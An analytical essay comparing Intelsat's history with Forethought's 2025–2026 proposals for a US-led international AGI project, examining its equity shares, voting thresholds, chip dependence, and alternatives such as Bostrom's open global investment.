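Intelsat started quickly. Early Bird entered service ten months after the first governments signed the agreement, though global coverage came about a year and a half late. But Comsat had ordered Early Bird before it had partners, so the agreement deserves more credit for the traffic and the foreign earth stations than for the satellite.

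Its best results were in coverage:

| | Members | Countries and territories served |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Over 80 | About 80 |
| Mid-1980s | About 110 | 170 |
| 1995 | 136 | Over 200 |

The Soviet Union, which had turned down the original terms in 1964, joined in July 1991, five months before it dissolved.

Intelsat's yearly charge for one voice channel also fell, from $32,000 in 1965 to less than $5,000 in 1984. After inflation, that is about one-twentieth of the original price, which matches Pelton's figure. Callers received much less of this reduction because Intelsat's charge was typically 8 percent or less of the price of a complete circuit. National telephone administrations added the largest markups, especially in developing countries.

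It is doubtful how much of the fall Intelsat caused. Cables improved at the same time, without a treaty organization to own them. Cowhey and Aronson reproduce these figures from a report written for Orion:

| Atlantic circuits | Cable | Intelsat (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 2,006 | 240 |
| 1972 | 10,579 | 10,133 |
| 1976 | 24,389 | 13,054 |
| 1982 | 44,509 | 42,253 |

Early Bird alone had raised capacity between North America and Europe by nearly two-thirds, so the cable column must include other routes as well. Still, cable capacity grew by about 20 percent a year and Intelsat's by about 35 percent. Intelsat's large share of traffic is weak evidence that customers preferred it, because the FCC required American carriers to balance their use of satellites and cables.

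Calls between rich countries would probably have become cheap without Intelsat, though perhaps a few years later. AT&T had wanted to launch its own satellites, and fibre would have arrived regardless. The American domestic market also suggests that competing satellite companies could offer a wide range of services at reasonable prices.

Intelsat made more difference on thin routes, those with little traffic. Wear writes that its competitors did not invest in these routes because they expected too little return. Wear was Intelsat's lawyer, but Galloway, a professor of politics, also thought fibre would never connect every country to every other. A private operator might still have sold capacity to poor countries, since a geostationary satellite covers them whether or not they pay. But it would have had little reason to charge Senegal the same as Britain, or to design satellites for hundreds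 of links that earned almost nothing. Intelsat did both from its early years. Its large earth stations limited the benefit, and it is not known how much of this subsidy reached poor countries rather than small rich ones.

Intelsat remained the single satellite system for most traffic between continents until PanAmSat's first launch in 1988. By June 1995 other operators had registered 124 orbital positions, and Intelsat had 19. Galloway called Intelsat "a great success" but expected it to become "just another actor in the market". The original aim of a single system made most sense when there was barely enough traffic to fill one. By the 1980s the busiest routes had enough traffic for several systems, and the main remaining reason for a monopoly was to pay for routes with little traffic.

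The United States kept much of its influence over Intelsat after it lost control. It had gotten a working system years before any rival, and its firms built most of the early satellites. Americans also often held the top job after Comsat's management ended. One of them, Richard Colino, had followed the 1964 talks as an FCC lawyer. In 1983, shortly before he became Director General, he argued against private competitors before the US Senate. Intelsat's Assembly had voted unanimously for the same position, but the United States allowed competitors anyway. It no longer had the votes to run Intelsat, but it had enough of the world's traffic to end the organization's monopoly without them.

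## What would an Intelsat for AGI look like?

Forethought takes its lessons mainly from Intelsat's early years, when the United States ran the system, and barely discusses the 1980s, when the US government let in competitors. Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Rose Hadshar wrote the institute's 2025 report. MacAskill wrote the 2026 note, which contains a list of members, a division of shares and a draft treaty in plain English.

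### The case from history

MacAskill and Hadshar call Intelsat a "proof of concept" because several governments shared a strategically important technology and largely achieved what they wanted, including quick global coverage and a near-monopoly that lasted more than a decade. They also think the United States did better than it would have alone, because imposing a system on other countries would have undermined the propaganda victory it wanted. Its allies got access to the technology and a say in running it.

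They suggest that a joint AI project could benefit both sides even more. The United States would get foreign researchers and resources, more influence over how AI develops, and a project that other countries regard as more legitimate than a purely American one. Allies would get access to the most advanced AI and some influence over it.

Their other lessons are about how to set up such a project. Weighted voting, with larger majorities for important decisions, would keep the United States in charge while giving its allies some power. Starting with a few countries and temporary terms would save time. In March 2025 they thought time might be short, because AGI could arrive within five years and governments or companies might settle on a worse arrangement first.

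The history supports the advice about speed better than it supports the claim that Intelsat is a proof of concept. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before it had any partners, so Intelsat mainly showed that countries can share ownership of a technology that one of them already knows how to build. It is weaker evidence that they could develop a new technology together.

MacAskill and Hadshar don't argue that a joint project is the right way to govern AGI, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. They write that their model is "moot" if centralizing AGI development turns out to be both undesirable and avoidable. They leave open who should join, how to divide votes and benefits, how to enforce the agreement, and which technologies members should keep to themselves. MacAskill's 2026 note proposes answers to most of these questions, though he expects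 many of the details to be wrong.

### Nine founders and their shares

Under Forethought's 2026 plan, the founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Ideally, the smaller democracies would form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, as the Europeans did in 1963. Other countries could join later as investors.

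Taiwan is also essential to the chip industry, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei". China could invest too, but he assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

He divides the equity, meaning ownership of the project, like this:

| Holder | Equity (%) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
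| The other eight founders together | 15 | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10 | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23 | Countries only |

The other eight founders would share 15 percent, an average of less than 2 percent each. In 1964 Britain alone had 8.4 percent of Intelsat, and America's partners together had 39 percent. Every country with more than 1 percent of the investment would have a seat on the board. If the eight split their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would almost certainly not get a seat.

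Countries in good standing would receive their 10 percent as a gift, with half divided equally among them and half by population. With about 190 countries, each would get less than 0.03 percent from the equal half. India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9 percent in all. It would therefore probably need to buy more equity to sit on the board, and it is unclear whether the gift would count as investment.

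MacAskill acknowledges that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. The founding countries have a little under a tenth of that population but would own two-thirds of the project. He defends the American share by arguing that the United States is essential to the plan and probably would not accept less.

The sums would be far larger than Intelsat's. MacAskill expects the largest training run, the computation that produces an AI model, to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that amount and the countries receiving free equity paid nothing, the United States would pay about $580 billion, compared with its $122 million share of Intelsat's original budget. The other founders would pay about $165 billion between them, and later investors about $255 billion.

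### What members and outsiders would agree to

Members would promise not to train AI models outside the project using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. They would also have to accept checks that these models could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as the technology improved.

The project would hire one or more companies to build its AI, and Forethought gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. This would avoid one weakness of Europa, the joint European rocket, which had nobody in overall technical charge. The project itself would own the resulting models. No company would be both manager and American shareholder, as Comsat was, because the American government would hold its own share. But companies worth more than $1 trillion could join as members, so a contractor might own part of the project that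 hired it.

Governments would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead of its competitors to slow down or pause at dangerous moments. He accepts that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner. In a footnote to the forum version of the note, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he argues that extra time is most valuable once AI systems can do research themselves, because much more safety work will then be possible.

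Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The founders would have ways to shut down the data centres, and each would hold an encrypted part of the model weights, so the United States could not simply take over the project.

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had not tried to train a model above the threshold without permission and had not attacked a member, for example by hacking. In return it would get:

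- a share of the profits, and of any resources that AI makes newly valuable
- paid access to the models that the project chose to offer, and trade in products made with AI
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty

Even these countries apparently could not buy advanced chips, since MacAskill lists access to them as a benefit of membership. His example is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. A country that lost its good standing would lose all trade related to AI. Intelsat restricted outsiders less, letting them use its satellites without joining.

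### Who could decide what

The United States could make any ordinary decision alone, as it could in Intelsat until 1973. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. In the draft treaty, Forethought lists these as major:

- which company to hire, and whether to give companies the rights to the technology
- when to put a model into use, and when to release its weights
- limits on the document that sets out how the AI should behave, for instance to stop it being loyal to one country or person
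- whether to reject a new member, and whether a non-member is in good standing
- changes to the treaty, and its enforcement

A two-thirds majority would also have to agree a policy linking the project's safety measures to the AI's abilities.

In 1964, Intelsat's budgets, charges, large contracts and launches all needed votes from America's partners. MacAskill's list includes the choice of company, but not the budget or the size and timing of training runs. Within the limits of the safety policy, the United States could therefore decide alone how much to spend and when to begin the next run.

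The two-thirds rule also protects the partners less than it seems to. If countries owned all the equity and could vote with it, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the nine founders together would have 67 percent, just over two-thirds. The other countries would have 33 percent, too little to block anything the founders agreed on.

Companies and individuals can buy equity but cannot vote, so their purchases increase the weight of the votes that remain. If they own *c* percent of the equity, the American share of the votes is

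52 ÷ (100 − *c*)

which reaches two-thirds when *c* is 22.

| Who owns the 23% for later investors | United States (% of votes) | All nine founders (% of votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries own all of it | 52.0 | 67.0 |
| Companies own half | 58.8 | 75.7 |
| Companies own all of it | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Companies own all of it, and free equity has no votes | 77.6 | 100.0 |

Companies might well buy that much, since some could raise the money more easily than most governments. If the buyers were American, 75 percent of the project would be American-owned.

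The same problem could arise on the first day. The project would sell the 23 percent in stages, and if unsold shares did not count, the United States would start with at least 67.5 percent of the votes. It would keep a two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the equity, or a larger share if the free equity had no votes. Until then, the draft treaty would allow the United States to rewrite the treaty by itself and to declare a country no longer in good standing, which would cut that country off from trade in AI.

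MacAskill's summary of the plan adds another safeguard, that two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision. The United States would then need the support of at least five of the other eight, however large its share of the votes. The other Five Eyes countries would provide only four, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could together block a major decision.

But the draft treaty does not include this rule. The omission is probably an oversight, because MacAskill presents the treaty as a more detailed version of the same plan. It still matters a great deal, because he thinks most of the benefit of a joint project would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. If the founders' consent is not required, those limits could depend on who buys the shares.

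Intelsat's negotiators had avoided this problem. The 1964 rules set the threshold for important decisions above the largest member's vote, whatever its size, so the United States always needed partners. The 1971 treaty also capped the largest member's vote.

| | 1964 | 1971 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of the vote | 61%, falling to no less than 50.6% | No more than 40% | 52%, possibly rising above two-thirds |
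| Could the United States pass an ordinary decision alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could it pass a major decision alone? | No | No | Possibly under the draft treaty; not if founders must consent |
| Could it block a major decision alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How long would the terms last? | Until members agreed permanent ones | No end date | Until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner |

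The 2026 plan is therefore closest to Intelsat's interim agreements, whose terms were the most favourable to the United States. MacAskill also calls his treaty interim, and an expert committee could decide when AGI had arrived, which would start the five-year period. But he does not explain what would happen if members missed the deadline, as Intelsat's members did.

### Why not another model?

In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar describes the Intelsat model as treating AGI like commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. A modern Manhattan Project would be an AGI project run by the American government alone. Forethought thinks a coalition would be more legitimate and would make it harder for one country to use AI to set up a dictatorship. By pooling countries' resources, a coalition might also get further ahead of its competitors. But it would probably be slower and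 more bureaucratic, and secrets would be harder to keep with more countries involved.

A project modelled on CERN would also have trouble keeping secrets. Physicists at CERN have little reason to hide their results, but an AGI project would have to prevent theft. Bostrom argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that this would be hard with staff from all over the world, some of them perhaps with diplomatic protection. MacAskill's plan has a smaller version of the same problem, which is partly why he limits the founders to nine countries.

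MacAskill thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than the one he proposes and more likely to include China. He rejects it mainly because he thinks it is less feasible. It would also need more concessions to authoritarian governments, and disagreements in the Security Council could paralyse it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes giving China much more power. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first two members of an executive council that could act only if both agreed. This requirement suits an agreement meant mainly to restrict AI, because the existing rules stay in place when the two disagree. It would suit a project to build AGI less well, because either country could stop the work by refusing to approve a budget.

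MacAskill is least sure that his plan is better than leaving AGI to private companies under good regulation. A joint project would be more likely to have a monopoly, which would reduce the pressure to race. But it would concentrate power and might be less innovative.

So far, the private route in the US has included little regulation. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026), the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority can impose penalties. Görgen is a critic of the deal, but if he describes it correctly, it falls well short of the regulation MacAskill has in mind.

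### Bostrom's alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively favours a modified version of the present system, which he calls open global investment, though he does not fully compare it with the Intelsat model and the other options. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Foreign governments could buy voting shares, perhaps capped at 20 percent for any one country.

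Bostrom thinks this would be quicker to set up than a treaty organization, because company law and property rights already exist and people trust them. Private investors could provide most of the money. AI companies would also prefer it, since under an Intelsat model they might become contractors for someone else's project. If rich and influential people owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover.

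Bostrom also points out that an Intelsat for AGI would not prevent rival projects by itself, just as Intelsat did not prevent Intersputnik. MacAskill's plan addresses this by having members ban rival training runs and cut off trade in AI with any outsider that starts one. Both measures are additions to the Intelsat model, and Bostrom notes that governments could combine similar measures with his own proposal.

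Bostrom concedes that some countries might prefer the Intelsat model, because a project run by governments might seem a more dignified way to bring AGI into the world than leaving it to a foreign company. It could also be fairer on tax, because an American company would pay most of its tax to the United States.

The plans also differ in how they limit the American government. Under Bostrom's, other countries could vote on what the company did but would have no formal vote on what the United States allowed or forbade it to do. MacAskill's rule requiring the founders' consent would give them a formal vote on the most important decisions. Bostrom's plan therefore relies more on the United States keeping its promises.

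*open global investment comparisons and critique*, an online explainer, reports the objection that even the United States may be unable to credibly promise to leave such companies alone. Bostrom replied that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country to keep its financial commitments. That is fairly weak evidence, because repaying a bond is much easier than leaving alone a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world.

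The explainer also reports an objection from the writer Wei Dai that Bostrom's plan would reward founders and early investors for building something dangerous. Bostrom replied that these people had followed the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily. MacAskill's plan would limit these rewards somewhat, because the project would own the models. But a company that had taken the same risks might still win the contract.

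### Should there be one project at all?

The most serious objection to any joint project is that it could become too powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that the first organization to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI then improved very quickly and the organization did not need outside help. A private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its own government starts with far more military and police power. By that reasoning, putting several governments behind one project increases the danger.

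*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about a global project that would take over AI development after a period of international restrictions. The project could become powerful relative to any one of the countries that created it, and setting it up might require more cooperation between governments than ever before.

MacAskill replies that a coalition of democracies is unlikely to become a dictatorship, because each country would fear the others and insist on checks. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader of a coalition is safer than a leader chosen at random. But this second argument works only if the median leader has the deciding vote. With 52 percent of the vote, the United States would control every ordinary decision, so the reply depends heavily on major decisions requiring the founders' consent.

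Leaving AGI to competing companies might not keep power divided either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly described three ways the race to build superintelligence could end, including one in which a single company becomes powerful enough to shut out all its rivals (The News International, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames*, 2026). If that is likely, the practical choice is between one project that several governments oversee and one that a single company controls under its own government's laws. If several companies are likely to remain closely matched, the case for centralizing is weaker.

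That case also depends on how much a monopoly would improve safety. A project with no close rival could pause to fix a problem, which a company in a race might not dare to do. But with only one project, everyone would depend on its judgement, and no competitor could demonstrate a safer approach.

MacAskill has become less confident that a joint project is a good idea. In the notes to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he explains that he now thinks it more likely that AI which improves its own software will accelerate progress only modestly, and that companies will make their AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would reduce the need for a monopoly. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of a 2026 interview, describes the joint project mainly as a safer alternative to a purely American one, not necessarily as the ideal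 path. He still thinks a joint project is worth designing in advance, in case a sudden political change leads governments to set one up in a hurry.

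## Do the conditions that produced Intelsat exist for AI?

In 1964 the United States was far ahead in satellites but needed foreign partners to complete international calls. The US government controlled the rockets, no company yet had a satellite business to lose, and the Pentagon could build its own satellites. The government also wanted to share satellite communications, hoping to win over other countries in the contest with the Soviet Union. An Intelsat for AI would need most of these conditions, or some other reason for governments to agree. In late 2026 only the American lead clearly remains, and its size depends heavily on how it is measured.

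### How large is the American lead?

The lead is largest in computing power. Most of these figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research group that tracks the industry:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI chips in 2026 | Nvidia: 5.9 million | Huawei: 1.5 million |
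| The same chips, counted as Nvidia H100s | 23 million | 880,000 |
| Capacity of one large data centre (Colossus 2 = 100) | 100 | 7 (Horinger) |
| AI revenue (OpenAI and Anthropic together = 100) | 100 | About 10 (six leading firms) |

The third row adjusts for each chip's power by comparing it with the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. American export controls are a large part of the reason, since they keep China from buying the best chip-making machines and limit its supply of fast memory.

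The gap between the AI models themselves is much smaller. According to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a report for a US congressional commission, most Chinese labs publish their model weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run their models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best downloadable models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026. In October they were six to seven months behind at cyber tasks such as hacking.

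The gap in satellites was closer to ten years, from Early Bird in 1965 to France and West Germany's Symphonie in 1974. Western countries that disliked Comsat's terms in 1964 had no alternative, whereas countries can now download Alibaba's Qwen if they dislike an American AI company's terms. Other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen by March 2026.

A downloaded model is only a partial substitute for a seat in a joint project, because the user has no say over the next model and the maker could stop releasing them. If AGI needs the very largest training runs, having less computing power may matter more than being a few months behind. But so far, much more computing has produced a fairly short lead. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu,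 now called Z.ai, made the open-weight model that came within six or seven months of the leaders at cyber tasks.

America's likely partners are further behind than China. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips, and Epoch AI described the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal. These allies are in about the same position as the Europeans in 1963, too weak to build a rival of their own. But China is now a second supplier, which makes it harder for the United States to offer take-it-or-leave-it terms.

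### What the United States needs from other countries

A satellite call needed an earth station at the far end and a telephone administration willing to connect it, so in 1964 a foreign government could keep the service out by doing nothing. A customer in Kenya can use an AI model running in Virginia over an ordinary internet connection. To keep an AI service out, a government has to ban something that its own companies and citizens may already be using.

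The United States depends on other countries for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only source of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, according to a 2023 article from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including those in American data centres (Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026)). Forethought concludes that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites.

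This kind of dependence is more dangerous for the United States but involves fewer countries. If France had refused to build an earth station, Comsat would have lost only the French traffic, whereas every advanced chipmaker would eventually be in trouble if ASML stopped selling its machines. But most countries make nothing the chip industry cannot replace, so they would have less bargaining power than they did when each controlled its own end of a telephone call.

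The threat would also take time to work, because ASML's existing machines would still be in the factories and most of the world's AI chips would still be in the United States. Forethought accepts that America's dependence could end once the country owned enough chips to develop AGI. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments would also have to give up a great deal of ASML's and TSMC's business to carry out the threat.

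MacAskill's plan would include the Netherlands as a founder but leave out Taiwan, the supplier the United States would find hardest to replace. An agreement among the founders would therefore not secure the supply of chips.

Washington is also trying to reduce its dependence by other means. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment, bringing the total to $265 billion and the number of planned factories to twelve (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026)). The department attributed the increase to a January trade deal with Taiwan.

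The factories will not end the dependence soon. In IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026), the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming predicts that less than 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production will be in the United States by 2029. Lien made this prediction in January, before the latest increase, but new factories take years to build. The Stimson Center also expects Taiwan to keep making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future. So the allies have leverage for now. The United States has so far responded to this leverage with investment and trade deals, which do not give anyone a vote on how it develops AI.

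### Who controls the chips?

In the 1960s the American government controlled the rockets, so it could decide which American companies reached orbit, as well as which foreign ones.

The US government has no such hold over AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The government does control exports. As under its 1965 policy on satellite technology, it can refuse to help a foreign rival, but export controls give it no say in how companies such as Microsoft use chips inside the United States.

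Export controls on chips are also easier to evade than control of launches was, because chips, unlike launches, can be smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Governments could gain more control in return for help. MacAskill says they could promise to buy a very large number of chips in advance, which would make it safer for Nvidia and TSMC to expand. They could also commission power plants and clear planning obstacles for data centres. In 2025 Forethought gave the cost of AGI as another reason why governments might become more involved. That reason looks weaker now, because companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, which is about what MacAskill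 expects the largest single training run to cost by 2030. That spending is spread across many companies' data centres, however, so one company might still want help with a run of that size.

### AT&T and today's AI companies

When Congress created Comsat, AT&T had one experimental communications satellite in orbit and no paying satellite customers. It had to give up its plan for its own satellite system, but it kept its cables and telephone business and received a large stake in Comsat.

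The leading AI companies already sell the product that a joint project would take over. Under MacAskill's plan, any company that did not win the project's contract would lose what is probably the most valuable part of its business. A big enough company could buy shares in the project, but it would be giving up far more than AT&T did.

Competition between the companies might make this easier. AT&T was too big for anyone to ignore, whereas a government that fell out with one AI lab could hire another. The company that expected to win the contract might even support the project. But a government would have to deal with both cloud companies and AI labs, because the cloud companies own most of the chips and some of the best models come from labs that rent them.

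Governments were also better prepared in 1964 than they are for AI. Forethought notes that they had treated communications as a strategic asset for at least half a century. By contrast, it estimates that by early 2025 they had been seriously involved in regulating AGI for only a year or two. In 1964, a minister in most countries could also commit the telephone network to an international agreement, whereas no minister in Britain or Germany can commit a leading AI company in the same way.

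Some company leaders want governments to do more. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged UN members to cooperate on AI safety, according to an Associated Press story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). But common safety standards, unlike a joint project, would leave the companies owning their models. The commitment that company heads signed at the White House six days later created no public authority that could penalize them.

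### Keeping military use separate

In 1964 the Pentagon could drop its plan to share Comsat's satellites and buy its own instead. Intelsat also excluded rockets from what its members shared, and rockets were the part of the technology with the most obvious military use.

With AI, members would be sharing the same capabilities that armies want. Forethought lists intelligence analysis, strategic planning, cyber attack and defence, drone control and military research among the likely uses of AGI. A defence ministry could run a separate copy of the system in its own data centre, but that copy would have much the same abilities as the civilian one.

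An experiment with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how close the two uses are. The developers of the Firefox browser publish fixes for security flaws before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model had used such fixes to write working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A company could use the same skill to test its own software. The result also weakens one argument for secrecy. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which is a Chinese model, so withholding a model of similar ability from Canada or Japan would achieve little. The argument for secrecy is strongest for models well ahead of any available to the public, which are the kind a joint project would build.

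Forethought thinks an Intelsat for AGI could still work if few countries had full access to the technology. Limiting membership to the Five Eyes would cause the fewest problems, because those countries already share secrets. But the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the countries that could withhold supplies, are not in the Five Eyes. Including them would mean trusting them with technology of great military value, whereas in 1964 the United States could bring neutral Switzerland into Intelsat without much worry.

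The report suggests AI might ease the problem in two ways. AI systems might be able to check reliably that nobody was using the shared models for military purposes. Or they might help defenders before they helped attackers, so that countries had less to fear from sharing. Forethought calls both "far from certain", and the Firefox attacks are a small piece of evidence against the second. A third option is to share the service but keep the weights secure, which MacAskill proposes to do by dividing the encrypted weights among the founders. That could prevent theft, but members would still have to agree on what the service was for.

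### What Washington is offering its partners

In 1961, Kennedy wanted other countries to see the United States sharing its technology. The American government has international AI initiatives in 2026, but they offer partners something other than shared technology.

The largest is Pax Silica, which the State Department began in December 2025 to protect the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The Netherlands, Germany and Argentina signed up at a summit in June 2026, bringing the number of supporters to more than twenty (IANS, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). At the summit Jacob Helberg, the under secretary in charge, presented a declaration that favoured growth policies over restrictions on AI.

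On 15 November ten governments signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration. As Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports, it proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, industrial sites, and the security of technology. The signatories do not closely match the founders that MacAskill has in mind:

| | Countries |
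|---|---|
| Signed, and founders in MacAskill's plan | United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea |
| Signed, but not founders in the plan | India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Founders in the plan, but did not sign | Canada, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany |

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates would not fit in a coalition of democracies, but they have money and energy. The choice of partners suggests that the US government mainly wants secure supplies and investment.

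The sums are also modest. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this the government had committed. Comsat's 1964 share sale raised about $2 billion in today's money, by Forethought's conversion. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by a Chinese state newspaper, called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain.

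The Kyoto Vision of October 2026 comes closer to sharing AI itself. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed using what the White House calls "super intelligence" to speed up science and giving researchers wider access to advanced computing (Prokerala's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the initiative, said it showed that the world was "ready to move forward with us". But a researcher who receives computing time is a user, like a country that leased Intelsat circuits without joining.

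No government appears to have proposed a joint AI project in 2026. The leaders most active on AI want to control it rather than own part of it. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes the leaders of Canada, France, Norway and Finland working together in September. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms, and Norway and Finland suggested worldwide supervision of AI. At the United Nations that month, other leaders called for a slower pace, more coordination and help for countries with less capacity. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls but wanted more practical solutions.

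This group could become the coalition of smaller democracies that MacAskill hopes for, although of the four, he lists only Canada as a founder. Canada also helped start the talks in 1962, but by then Kennedy had invited other countries to take part. In 2026 the leaders who spoke to Zeff and colleagues saw the United States as reluctant to address the risks at all. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, summed up President Trump's position as "The only thing that matters is beating China".

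American policy on chips is more mixed than that. The government withholds the best equipment from China, but by the time the think tank IFP argued against H200 sales in 2026, Nvidia had made about 250,000 of these older chips for Chinese buyers. IFP said the factories could have made newer chips for American companies, which were short of them, so the United States lost more computing power with each H200 sold than China gained. Both sides of the dispute treat chips as something to sell or withhold, and neither proposes the shared ownership that Washington chose for satellites.

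### Do the differences help or defeat the model?

MacAskill and Hadshar anticipated these differences in their 2025 report and argued that some of them make an agreement easier. One is the size of the market, which they put at about $23 billion for satellite communications and over $600 billion for AI. AGI could be worth far more than either, so even a small share might be enough for allies to accept terms that favoured the United States. Another is US dependence on Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, which gives the United States more to gain from an agreement and its allies more power to improve the terms.

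Both arguments also support the opposite conclusion. If a small share of AGI is worth a fortune, the United States has more reason to keep all of it. According to the report itself, the Intelsat talks were quick partly because the Europeans were weak. Stronger allies would hold out longer, which would be a problem if AGI is close.

The timing of the bargain has also changed, which may be the most serious problem with using Intelsat as a model. In 1964 the United States was in a hurry to reach a deal, and both sides expected its lead to shrink. With AI, the United States may expect its position to strengthen. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips, and TSMC's American factories will slowly reduce US dependence on Taiwan. A government that expects to need its partners less each year has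 little reason to offer them a treaty now, so the allies should be more eager than the United States to reach a deal soon.

MacAskill's 2026 note describes what they could do about it. They could refuse to supply chips or lithography machines, or threaten to supply China instead. They could also stop their citizens from working on American AI, close their markets to it, or build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI". In the extreme, some might threaten cyber attacks or war. He concedes that many such demands are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but argues that governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and that whoever built it first could leave them powerless. Because his plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions, he thinks even weak threats might be enough.

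He also lists what the United States would gain: partners to share the cost, priority access to scarce chips, and researchers who might not want to work for a purely American project. The United States can already get much of this separately. Private investors are paying, Pax Silica and the agreement with Taiwan address supplies, and foreign researchers can work for American companies. The gain it could not easily get alone is an agreement by other countries not to train rival models, which would be worth much less if China did not join.

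Whether the project could be formed therefore depends mostly on what American leaders believe about AI. MacAskill describes two cases. In the first, they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and sharing costs is among the better reasons to join. In the second, they expect AI to improve itself so quickly that the economy could double in a year, and both the gains and the threats become large enough to change their minds. He thinks the project is more likely to form in the second case, but that the first case is more likely to occur.

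Beliefs of this kind can change fast. Kennedy asked Congress for money for communications satellites only six weeks after Gagarin's flight. But the government controlled the rockets then, and no company was yet selling the technology. A president who similarly changed their mind about AI would first have to reach terms with the companies that own the chips and the models.

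## Could such an agreement restrain the country that leads in AI?

In 1964, the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink. The promise to renegotiate Intelsat's terms was therefore valuable to the other members, who did get better terms in 1971. A joint AI project could make the same promise, but it might be much less valuable. If AI can do much of the research that produces better AI, the leading country would have the best AI for that research and may pull further ahead. Its partners would then have less bargaining power at the renegotiation than when they signed.

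Forethought wrote in 2025 that the United States might be less willing to give up future influence if its dominance was growing. Forethought left open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive advantage.

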